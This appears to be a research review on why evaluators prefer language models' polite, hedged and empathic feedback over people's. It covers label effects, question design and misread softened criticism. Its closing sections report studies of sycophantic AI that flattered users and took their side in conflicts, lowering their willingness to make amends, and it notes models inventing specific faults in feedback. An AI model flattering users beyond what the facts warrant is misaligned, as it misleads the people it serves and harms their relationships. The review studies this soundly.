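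People also seem to trust confident advice more in conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes a quiz in which human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, and the models persuaded more people. The paper suggests that the models' confident style may have made people trust them more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those models, also wrote some of the replies in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment, where models hedged their praise more than people did. How much a model hedges therefore probably depends on whether it is trying to persuade someone or commenting on their poem.

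Even readers who take a hedge purely as a report of doubt disagree about how much doubt it expresses. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), GPT-5 mini worded factual answers with varying degrees of confidence in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. These were about 23 percentage points apart on average in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers read the most confident wordings as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. Participants were asked only about confidence, so the results don't show whether anyone found the hedged answers kinder.

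### When hedges soften

The experiment Steele describes is the closest test of whether hedges sound considerate. In that study, reported in 2013, Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler showed observers videos of a helper giving instructions to novice bakers. Actors playing the helper read scripts with hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", fillers such as "you know" and "like", both, or neither. In some videos a robot's image covered the human helper, but the soundtrack stayed the same.

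Observers rated how considerate, controlling and likeable the helper seemed. Hedges or fillers alone improved their impression, but using both did not improve it further. Robots that spoke this way were rated more favourably than humans who did, possibly because casual speech from a robot surprised people. The helper clearly knew how to make cupcakes, so the hedges softened the instructions rather than expressing real doubt.

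A year later, Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014) ran a similar study, *Let Me Tell You!*, with 45 people and robots that gave drawing instructions. One direct instruction was to sketch an oval for a koala's nose. The indirect version began "Great! Now, to add a nose, let's sketch". People liked the robots more and found them less controlling when they used indirect wording. But indirect wording made the robots seem more considerate only to people who watched a video of someone else drawing. Ratings from those who did the drawing themselves did not differ significantly. The indirect version also contains praise and "let's", so any benefit may not have come from hedging.

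Each group had only 15 people, so the difference between watching and taking part needs confirmation. It matters for Zhao and Hawkins' results because their evaluators also judged remarks addressed to someone else.

Zhao and Hawkins expect hedging to backfire in some settings. They contrast "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with "I love your creativity here" followed by a suggestion. They think a model that writes the first where a person would write the second may seem cold or insincere. This is plausible, since a hedge can keep the listener at a distance as well as spare their feelings.

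Hedges could also make a model seem less warm by making it seem less capable. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a model's warmth and competence across three levels. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one made the model seem warmer, with about 64% of the effect of the same step in warmth. It also made the model seem more able to share feelings, with about half the effect of that step in warmth. Raising competence further had no significant effect on either. So hedging may reduce a model's perceived warmth if it makes the model look clueless, but may have little effect if the model already seems competent.

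None of these studies varied only the softening hedges in a language model's written feedback and measured how caring it seemed. The baking experiment isolated hedges, but in actors' speech. The study by Hosking and colleagues used language models' written answers, but it changed their content and measured quality. Older research on spoken advice therefore gives some support to the idea that evaluators prefer models' responses because their hedges sound kind, but the idea has not been tested directly.

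### Does a detailed reply look like effort?

People often judge how much someone cares by the effort they make. A friend who writes three careful paragraphs has taken time over them, and someone who mentions a detail from a long post has evidently read it. A model can write such paragraphs and mention such details within seconds, but an evaluator who doesn't know the source may still credit the writer with time and attention. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that models tend to write longer messages than people and to prefer full words such as "mathematics" to "math", and that readers may take these habits as signs of effort or concern.

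Ruben and colleagues' analysis gives this some support. Among ChatGPT's replies, a group of features they call "conscientious", made up of collaborative language and an unhurried manner, predicted higher empathy ratings in addition to the relationship-oriented group. A reply could therefore get a higher empathy rating for seeming unhurried even if it contained no more validation than another. But the analysis doesn't separate the two conscientious features, and coders, not the participants, judged how hurried each reply seemed.

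There is less evidence about polished wording. Hosking and colleagues also told models to use either simple or complex language, and workers rated the complex answers slightly higher for quality. This fits Zhao and Hawkins' suggestion that evaluators liked the models' more formal vocabulary. But the workers rated only quality, so their ratings don't show whether complex language made the answers seem more caring.

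The labels in Ruben and colleagues' experiment also test whether participants valued ChatGPT's replies because they imagined a physician putting effort into them. If so, the advantage should have shrunk when the replies were labeled as AI-written.

| Participants believed the author was | Empathy rating, ChatGPT's replies | Empathy rating, physicians' replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician | 3.65 | 2.58 | 1.07 |
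| AI | 3.30 | 2.33 | 0.97 |

The difference hardly changed, so most of ChatGPT's advantage can't depend on readers believing that a person had spent time on the reply. Readers may value the detail itself, or signs of effort may affect them even when they know that no one made an effort. The test isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the label, and the groups who believed that AI was the author ended up about half as large as the others.

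No one in these studies asked evaluators how much effort they thought the writer had made, so inferred effort is only a reasonable guess about why attentive replies do well.

### Which explanation fits the polite-feedback data?

The template for comforting people doesn't fit Jenny's case well. She asks for an opinion on a poem, so there is no distress to validate and hardly anything to paraphrase. By Gueorguieva and colleagues' definitions, the model's reply probably starts with an emotional expression ("I loved the effort you put into your poem"), then offers encouragement and ends with advice. It wouldn't match the template because it has no paraphrase or validation near the start.

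The person's reply, which calls Jenny talented and tells her to put in more effort, uses much the same tactics, so a list of tactics can't distinguish the two replies very well. The clearer difference is that only the model's reply comments on particular features of the poem. Ruben and colleagues found a similar difference, in that ChatGPT's replies were further ahead of the physicians' on personal attention than on validation or praise.

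The results by goal are weak evidence that hedging explains why evaluators preferred the models' responses. The models' greater use of negative politeness and evaluators' preference for them over people were both most noticeable when the speaker wanted to inform. But the extra negative politeness was in feedback on good performances, where there is little bad news to soften.

Apparent effort is also a weaker explanation here than for the medical forum, because a short spoken remark gives little sign of how long anyone worked on it. The remark can still show attention, and a comment on rhythm and flow sounds like it came from someone who listened.

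The content and arrangement of the models' replies are therefore the best-fitting explanation for the preference, particularly the "COMPLIMENT but SUGGESTION" pattern that Zhao and Hawkins often saw in the models' feedback on poor performances. This pattern makes criticism easier to accept and gives the listener something to do. No one has tested whether it caused the preference, and it can't explain the models' lead for good performances, if they had one. If specific suggestions did win votes, part of the models' lead came from details they had invented.

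## How does the result change with who judges, what they are told and what they are asked?

Evaluators in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment compared two remarks meant for someone else, without knowing which one a model had written. Someone who shows a chatbot their own poem, by contrast, knows that a machine is answering, cares about the answer, and usually sees only one. Several experiments have changed one of these conditions at a time.

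### Changing only the label

Researchers measure the label effect by keeping the text the same and changing what they tell people about its author. Rubin, Li and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 people (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). Participants described an emotional experience of their own and read a reply to it. A model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive.

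In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while the AI or the other person supposedly wrote to them. Believing in a human author raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study with 272 people, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4, and found an effect of 0.47. (She is not the Zhao who worked with Hawkins.)

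The label's effect depends on the kind of empathy a reply expresses. Rubin and colleagues also had the model write replies that emphasised different parts of empathy. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when the reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings, but it made more when the reply expressed shared feelings or concern. Readers can judge from the text whether a reply has understood them, but a claim to share their pain is true only if the writer can feel.

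Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), people found advice less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when they thought it came from AI, but no harder to understand. Advice that supposedly came from a human working with AI scored as badly as advice from AI alone.

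An AI label can also make support more comforting. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of 3,341 employed Americans who received support after small unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People who believed the support came from AI worried less that the supporter would think badly of them, so they felt better. An AI label can therefore make a reply easier to accept, even though it can also make the reply seem less caring. The studies measured these benefits right after the support, so they may not last.

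### Crossing the label with the real author

A model wrote all the replies in Rubin and colleagues' main comparison, so that comparison can't show whether the label effect is large enough to cancel a model's advantage over people. Testing this requires replies from both people and models, each shown under both human and AI labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 50 pieces of advice from people and 50 from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, all written for a friend whose relationship might be ending.

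In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five of the texts. The researchers told each person that all the texts came from humans, that all came from AI, or nothing about the author. Participants rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Statement | Real author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would be satisfied with this advice | GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
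| | People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| The author detects the person's feelings | GPT-4 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 3.98 |
| | People | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| The author has had similar feelings or experiences | GPT-4 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| | People | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| The author wants to engage with empathy | GPT-4 | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.13 |
| | People | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.86 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher on three of the four statements under every label. The two sources didn't differ significantly on the fourth, about similar feelings or experiences.

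The comparison closest to ordinary life is between GPT-4's advice labelled as AI and people's advice labelled as human. With these labels, GPT-4 led by 0.27 points on satisfaction, compared with 0.48 without labels, so knowing the author reduced its lead by a little under half.

Festor and colleagues report only limited evidence of a bias against AI. However, the AI label had the lowest average in all eight rows of the table. They also counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. The label's effect on satisfaction had a p-value of 0.038, which would count as significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

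The second experiment, with 500 people, showed the label on every page with a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.31 points and the rating for similar feelings by 0.33, both significant by the strict test. The effects on the other two statements would again pass the usual test. The label effect in these experiments therefore looks small and fairly consistent. The source effect was larger, and in the second experiment GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher on satisfaction.

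### Why the label effect varies in size

Inattention is one likely reason for the difference between the two experiments. In the first, 31% of participants couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded these people, but the others may not have paid much attention to the label either. The exclusions also left groups of very different sizes, from 155 to 268 people, which may no longer have been comparable.

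The choice of texts may explain why both experiments found less bias than earlier work. Festor and colleagues picked the texts that other readers had judged most human-sounding, from a set written under instructions to sound human. An AI label may lower a text's ratings less when the text has no obvious signs of machine writing. Measuring each part of empathy with a single question also makes the ratings noisier, so a small effect is harder to detect.

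Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to AI-written text. Dora Zhao's December 2025 replication counts somewhat against this, since she found no sign that the label effect had shrunk.

It may matter more that Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice for someone else. Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own experience and believed that someone had spent a minute answering it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), recipients also described their own difficult situations and read replies written by people or by Microsoft's Bing Chat. They felt more heard by the AI's messages, but less so when they believed a message came from AI. With honest labels, they felt equally heard by both, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues note. Honest labels therefore removed the model's whole advantage among these recipients, but less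 than half of it among Festor and colleagues' observers. The studies used different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Seeing both human and AI labels may also affect which responses people prefer. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Pareek and Jain in which 84 clinical psychology students rated excerpts from therapy conversations, three from real therapists and three from a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-4. When the students didn't know the sources, they rated the AI's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and correctness. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they thought came from humans, and when the researchers revealed the true sources, they preferred the real therapists' excerpts.

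Here the label completely outweighed the text. Unlike Festor and colleagues' participants, these students saw both labels, which encouraged them to compare the supposed authors. They were also training for a profession that AI might seem to threaten. By the last phase they knew the researchers had misled them, and some may have been correcting their earlier answers. Because the study used only six excerpts, its result is weak evidence about therapists and models in general.

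### Choosing whom to hear from

A person can think a model's reply is better and still prefer to hear from a human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht tested this in four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that actually came from the source they had picked. In the fourth, participants described their own experiences, and the researchers had replies written specially for them.

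| Study | Source of the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering, adults online | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined suffering, students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined good and bad events, students | Selected writers and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Own experiences, adults online | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

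The first study's rating averages several questions, and the other studies' ratings are for empathy alone. GPT-4o wrote the AI's replies in every study except the third, which reused GPT-4 and human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study than in the first two, probably because the human replies were better.

Wenger and colleagues call this result a paradox, but it is less puzzling if the choice and the rating measure different things. Participants chose a source before they saw the reply, so they were deciding who they wanted to hear from, and they rated the words afterwards. In the first three studies they made 16 or 20 consecutive choices, so the replies they had already read may have influenced their later choices. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human who would read about their experience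 but not reply, so they evidently saw some value in being heard by a person, apart from any message.

A 58% preference for humans doesn't contradict a 66% win rate for models, because the first measures whose company people choose and the second measures which of two texts they choose without knowing who wrote them.

Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort they thought had gone into each reply, which the studies of supportive wording did not ask. Participants credited the AI with more effort in all four studies, even though they knew a machine had written the reply. Replies that seemed more effortful also got higher ratings for empathy. This supports the idea that detailed replies do well because they seem to have taken more effort. But participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, and they may have thought a reply took more effort because they already liked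 it for other reasons.

### Getting the partner one wanted

Wenger and colleagues' participants read an AI's reply only when they had just asked for one, so anyone who always chose humans never rated the AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* by asking people which partner they wanted and then assigning one at random.

The main analysis covers 944 people who spent five minutes in a text conversation about a recent emotional experience. Their partner was GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also found their partner more empathic. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy.

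The title slightly overstates the result, because people who had wanted a human were still 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI than with a human, though this difference was significant only when the researchers combined two experiments. But the AI's advantage was clearly larger among people who had asked for an AI.

Shi and colleagues had another model score the AI's messages for empathy and found no difference between those sent to people who had wanted an AI and those sent to people who hadn't. The two groups therefore seem to have reacted differently to similar messages. This doesn't show that choosing caused the difference, because people who ask for an AI probably already like AI more, and the researchers randomised the partner but not the choice.

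The human listeners were also a weak comparison. They wrote about 15 words per turn, while the AI wrote about 57. They were other online participants who had a few minutes to comfort a stranger by typing, so we can infer little from the result about how the AI would compare with friends or trained supporters.

Most people in these experiments wanted the AI (70% in the first and 63% in the second), whereas most of Wenger and colleagues' participants chose humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged when they expect a conversation than when they expect a single reply. Before choosing, their participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgemental.

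The result also depends on whom people take "human" to mean. In a separate month-long study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. At the start, 82% included a human among their choices and only 25% included a chatbot. The question didn't specify a stranger, so many were probably thinking of friends or family.

These preferences can also change quickly, because a choice made in advance is partly a guess about what the experience will be like. After the five-minute conversations, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI the next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

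### What the question asks

GPT-4's relationship advice compared much better with people's advice on one of Festor and colleagues' questions than on another, even though the same people judged the same texts. When the advice had no label, GPT-4's scored 0.53 points higher than people's for detecting feelings but 0.17 points lower for having had similar feelings or experiences. The first difference is a clear win for the model and the second isn't significant, so the conclusion of a study with only one of these questions would depend on which one it used.

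*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) changed the question in a different way. The researchers took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and collected two popular human comments on each, along with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing the sources, 161 people who give advice at work ranked the four replies, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much they would help someone who followed them for several months.

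Both models' responses beat both human comments for overall effectiveness, and their lead was larger for long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well on effectiveness. GPT-4o did better on long-term benefit, but the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second study, 49 people ranked edited versions of the human comments and of GPT-4o's replies. A human comment improved by a model ranked highest overall, but a GPT-4o reply improved by a model ranked highest for long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this reversal, so it needs confirmation. Participants also always answered the long-term question second and were told to think again, which may have encouraged some of them to change their ranking. Nobody followed the advice, so participants could only predict its benefit.

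The choice of question matters even more for polite feedback, where a reply can be kind, suitable and realistic to different degrees. Evaluators who see the two replies to Jenny's poem could reasonably give different answers to these questions:

- **"Which do you prefer?"** lets evaluators use their own taste. Someone who likes warmth can choose the warmer reply without thinking much about Karen's opinion.
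- **"Which is more appropriate?"** directs attention to the situation. Evaluators have to consider that Karen thinks the poem deserves no hearts, that she wants to be both honest and kind, and how well she knows Jenny.
- **"Which would Karen say?"** asks for a prediction. A slightly clumsy reply may win because real people are often clumsy.

Evaluators might also answer the third question by choosing the reply that sounds more human. A model's reply could then lose for being too polished, even if they would rather receive it.

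Zhao and Hawkins asked the people who wrote replies to type what the speaker would be most likely to say. Someone who took this literally would aim for a realistic remark rather than the best possible one, and could easily lose if evaluators choose the reply they like more. The models had the same scenarios, but developers have trained them on people's preferences, so the replies they produce as likely may already lean towards ones that people like. Asking a separate group of evaluators each of the three questions would show how much of the 66% depends on the question.

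### Who does the judging

Zhao and Hawkins worried that observers might react less strongly to politeness than recipients do. For supportive messages, both groups still seem to prefer the same source. Recipients in Yin and colleagues' study felt more heard by the AI's messages than by people's, and those in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study rated GPT-4o's replies higher even though they knew the source.

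The result may be different for polite criticism. Someone describing a bad week wants comfort, which a warm reply provides. Jenny has asked for an opinion on her poem, so a reply can hurt her or leave her with a false idea of it. An observer loses nothing if Karen's criticism is too vague to use. A direct test would have people submit something they had made, then ask both them and a group of observers to judge the same feedback.

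Evaluators' expertise has no consistent effect. Clinicians favoured ChatGPT over the forum's physicians more strongly than ordinary readers did, but in another study physicians favoured dermatologists over GPT-3.5 more clearly than lay people did. Pareek and Jain had no group of untrained evaluators, so their study can't show whether the students' training made a difference. The participants whom Kumar and colleagues call experts were mostly teachers, coaches, human resources staff and others in similar jobs, and the researchers acknowledge that the term may not strictly apply.

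An evaluator's ability to check a response probably matters more than being called an expert. The specialists in Hannover could tell that GPT-3.5 had made mistakes about drugs, whereas a layperson might have noticed only the tone. A poet would have no such advantage with Jenny's poem, because the scenario doesn't include its text. If it did, a poet could see whether the rhythm needed work, and might mark down a response for a made-up fault that an ordinary evaluator would accept.

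Evaluators also judge replies by their own rules of courtesy. In the Persian custom of taarof, a taxi driver may politely refuse payment, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. An evaluator who doesn't know the custom might prefer a reply that thanks the driver and accepts the free ride, which an Iranian would probably find rude. *We Politely Insist* (2025), a test of how well language models handle taarof, found that replies often broke the custom even when they scored as polite on standard measures.

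The 66% figure may not hold for Iranian or Japanese evaluators. They might penalise a model for missing a custom, or prefer its formality to the casual wording that online workers tend to use.

### Reading one reply or comparing two

The same evaluator may judge a reply differently when another is shown beside it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee found a similar effect in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one, but when separate groups each saw only one, the group that saw the new-looking dictionary was willing to pay more.

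This happens because some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number means little until they see a larger one. A torn cover, however, is obviously a flaw even without a comparison. People who see two options side by side therefore give more weight to differences they would otherwise overlook.

Length and detail in feedback, like the number of entries, may be hard to judge without a comparison. If Jenny received only the 12-word reply, she would probably not notice that it lacked a comment on rhythm and flow, but an evaluator who sees the 26-word reply beside it would. "It was horrible, my eyes are bleeding" would seem harsh with or without a comparison. Forced choices could therefore exaggerate the benefit of an extra suggestion more than the harm done by an insult. This would fit Suh and colleagues' finding that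 length made no difference when people rated one reply at a time.

The models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on side-by-side comparison. Each participant in Ruben and colleagues' study read only one reply, and ChatGPT still scored higher than the physicians. Festor and colleagues' participants also rated texts one at a time, though each read five and could compare them from memory. But these studies concerned medical answers and relationship advice. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage remains when each person sees only one short remark about someone's work, where two replies may differ by only a few words.

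| Design choice | Likely change in the result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say that AI wrote the reply | Lowers ratings, and may shrink or remove the model's lead | Strong for the direction, mixed for the size |
| Ask people to choose a source before reading | Often favours humans, but can favour AI when the human is a stranger to chat with | Good, but depends on the setting |
| Assign AI to people who wanted a human | Shrinks the AI's lead | Moderate, because choice was not randomised |
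| Ask about shared feelings instead of satisfaction | Removes the model's clear lead | Moderate, from two experiments with one question each |
| Ask about long-term benefit | Widens the lead over forum comments, and may reorder the models | Weak |
| Use recipients instead of observers | Supportive replies from models still do well, and the label may matter more | Moderate for support, absent for polite criticism |
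| Use experts instead of lay people | No consistent direction | Weak |
| Use evaluators with other norms of courtesy | Unknown for choices between people and models | Very weak |
| Show one reply instead of two | Probably reduces the benefit of length and detail | Moderate in general, absent for short polite feedback |

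## Does the preferred response serve the person who receives it?

Suppose Jenny likes the model's reply about her poem and sends the poem to a magazine. The reply misled her, because Karen had given the poem no hearts. Zhao and Hawkins measured only which reply evaluators preferred. To find out whether a reply serves its recipient, researchers also have to measure what she understands from it and what she does next.

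### What people hear in softened criticism

Zhao and Hawkins warned that people might misread a model's hedges, but they didn't test this. They showed evaluators the true rating next to each reply, so the wording could not mislead the evaluators about it. They also didn't ask the evaluators what Jenny would conclude.

Psychologists had already studied this kind of misunderstanding with the word "some". "Some people loved your poem" normally suggests that not everyone did, because a speaker who knew that everyone did would have said so. Linguists call this a scalar inference, in which the listener hears a weak word and assumes that a stronger one on the same scale, here "all", would be false. But "some people hated your poem" could be a gentle way of saying that everyone did.

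Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine that the five other members of a poetry club had discussed their poem. When the students read that "some people loved" the poem, 17% thought it possible that everyone had loved it. When they read that "some people hated" it, 42% thought it possible that everyone had hated it.

Politeness seems to explain this better than bad news in general does. In a second experiment, students in Durham rated, out of 10, how likely a speaker would be to say "some" if she knew that all six people felt the same way. When the listener had done the work, such as cooking a chili, they rated "some people hated" 5.6 and "some people loved" 4.1. When the listener had no stake, as with a restaurant's chili, the ratings were 4.3 and 3.9, and the difference was not significant.

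The third experiment showed that people can find the same sentence both kind and inaccurate. Students rated a speaker's kindness 7.3 out of 10 when she said that "some" people hated the listener's work although all six had, but only 5.7 when three of the six had hated it and "some" was the right word. Precision ratings showed the opposite pattern, with "some" scoring about 3 when the truth was "all" and about 7 when it was half, averaged over good and bad news. Evaluators choosing the kinder remark could therefore prefer a different one from evaluators choosing the more accurate remark, even if they all agreed on how kind and how accurate each remark was.

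Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, repeated the first experiment online with a speech instead of a poem. The difference was smaller, with 45% for "hated" and 32% for "loved". It grew when they made clear that the speaker had talked to everyone in the audience, with 45% for "hated" and 12.5% for "loved".

They also suggest that listeners may understand that the speaker is telling them "not everyone hated it" but not believe her. People took no longer to read the bad news than the good news, but they took longer to answer the question about it, which fits this explanation. The most telling pattern was that only people who suspected the worst about bad news were slow to answer, but it narrowly missed significance in both experiments. Whichever explanation is right, people who read the same softened sentence split almost evenly on whether the whole audience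 might have hated the speech.

Politeness can also affect how people interpret "or". In Feeney and Bonnefon (2012), *Politeness and Honesty Contribute Additively to the Interpretation of Scalar Expressions*, a publisher tells an author that because of poor sales she will get lower royalties "or" no advance. Participants were less willing to rule out both happening than when the publisher offered two pieces of good news. The effect was small but appeared in two groups of students. People who considered themselves honest were also more likely to take "or" to mean "one or the other but not both", so how a softened remark is understood depends partly on who hears it.

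Listeners can also overcorrect for politeness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or doubtful?* (2006), found that people judge a "possible" illness more likely when it is more severe, because they think the speaker is being tactful. If a doctor says "possible" only out of uncertainty, the patient hears worse news than the doctor meant to give. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) describes such confusion as sometimes useful when little is at stake but dangerous in a flight emergency or a choice of treatment.

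### What people hear in hedged praise

The models in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment kept hedging even when the speaker thought highly of the work. Research on "some" has tested a roughly similar case, in which a speaker says that some people loved a speech although everyone did. In the clearer version of Mazzarella and colleagues' experiment, 87.5% of people told that "some" loved their speech concluded that not everyone had. Bonnefon and colleagues' students rated the kindness of such understated praise at just 3.7 out of 10. Understating praise may therefore misinform more people than understating criticism, and may also offend them.

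The problem is worse if a model hedges more indiscriminately than people do. Suppose half of all analyses are flawed, and a human reviewer calls 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the good ones "reasonably sound". Someone who gets this comment should put the chance of a flaw at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If a model uses the phrase for 80% of flawed analyses and 70% of good ones, the chance is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, compared with 50% before the comment. A person who reads the model's hedge as if a human had written it will greatly overestimate the chance of a flaw. These rates are invented, and no one has measured them for real models, but they show how a hedge can sound considerate while giving the recipient almost no information.

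### Politeness is not sycophancy

Misunderstood politeness is an accident, since the speaker may have wanted to be both honest and kind. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that goes beyond what the facts or the person's interests warrant. These invented replies to a poem worth no hearts show that Karen could be polite without being sycophantic, or the other way round.

| | Honest | Sycophantic |
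|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "It's bad." | "It's perfect. Ignore anyone who disagrees." |
| Polite | "I can tell you worked hard on this, but I don't think it succeeds." | "I loved it! You have such a gift." |

The two overlap when kind wording changes the message. For example, Jenny hears that the rhythm and flow of a poem "could use some improvement" when the poem is worth no hearts.

Researchers disagree about which polite behaviors count as sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier framework counted hedged language and the validation of feelings as signs of sycophancy. Under that definition, many ordinary polite replies are sycophantic to some degree. Rehani and colleagues also began with hedging as one of nine possible facets of sycophancy, but none of the eight statements in their final scale mentions it.

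### Advice that people rated higher and that made them less willing to apologise

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study to measure both how much people like a response and how it affects them. Its two experiments, with 1,604 participants, were about conflicts with friends, relatives and others.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post. Cheng and colleagues picked four posts whose writers were in the wrong according to other Reddit users but not GPT-4o. Each participant read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the writer's side, or a version rewritten to say that the writer was in the wrong.

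In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers secretly instructed the model to treat each person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the model's replies and how right they themselves had been in the conflict. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves, and the researchers averaged these answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

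| Sycophantic AI compared with the critical AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the live conversations, the AI that agreed with people left them about half a point less willing to make amends on a seven-point scale, and they rated its quality 0.46 points higher. Both effects were modest, but the combination matters more than their size, because anyone who looked only at the quality ratings would have picked the AI that made people less willing to make amends. Participants were about equally likely to call the two AIs "objective" or "fair", so the agreement did not strike them as bias.

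In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also gave half the replies a close friend's casual tone. The tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, but taking the person's side did change their judgement. This is good evidence for treating politeness and sycophancy as separate.

However, the only alternative to the sycophantic AI was one that condemned the user. No group talked to a balanced AI or to no AI, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live experiment, no outsider had judged who was at fault either. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an AI that said so would have served them well.

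Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. Ordinary requests for advice provide stronger evidence that models lean towards the user, because the models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did.

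### A fairer comparison, and three weeks of use

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral AI to the comparison. They used GPT-4o to create a sycophantic AI that affirmed people's views, a challenging one that questioned them, and a neutral one that presented several perspectives. All three had the same instructions on tone and format.

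In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each of three AIs, including a sycophantic one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more or less likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective.

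The result suggests that people can prefer an AI for how it makes them feel without thinking that its advice is better. But the participants judged the advice themselves, and nobody checked whether it was good. Nearly half of them chose one of the other two AIs over the sycophantic one.

A longer experiment followed 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI while the others had 12 conversations with one over three weeks. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where encouragement might do harm. People who talked to a sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who talked to a neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

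This effect is small (0.20 standard deviations), and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. The researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly, but the people who used no AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the gap might partly reflect a benefit of the neutral AI.

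Ibrahim and colleagues also tested 1,099 people on conflicts like those in Cheng and colleagues' study. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more than the neutral AI had, or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the result adds to the suspicion that some of the earlier effect came from the AI that condemned people.

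### When validation becomes too much

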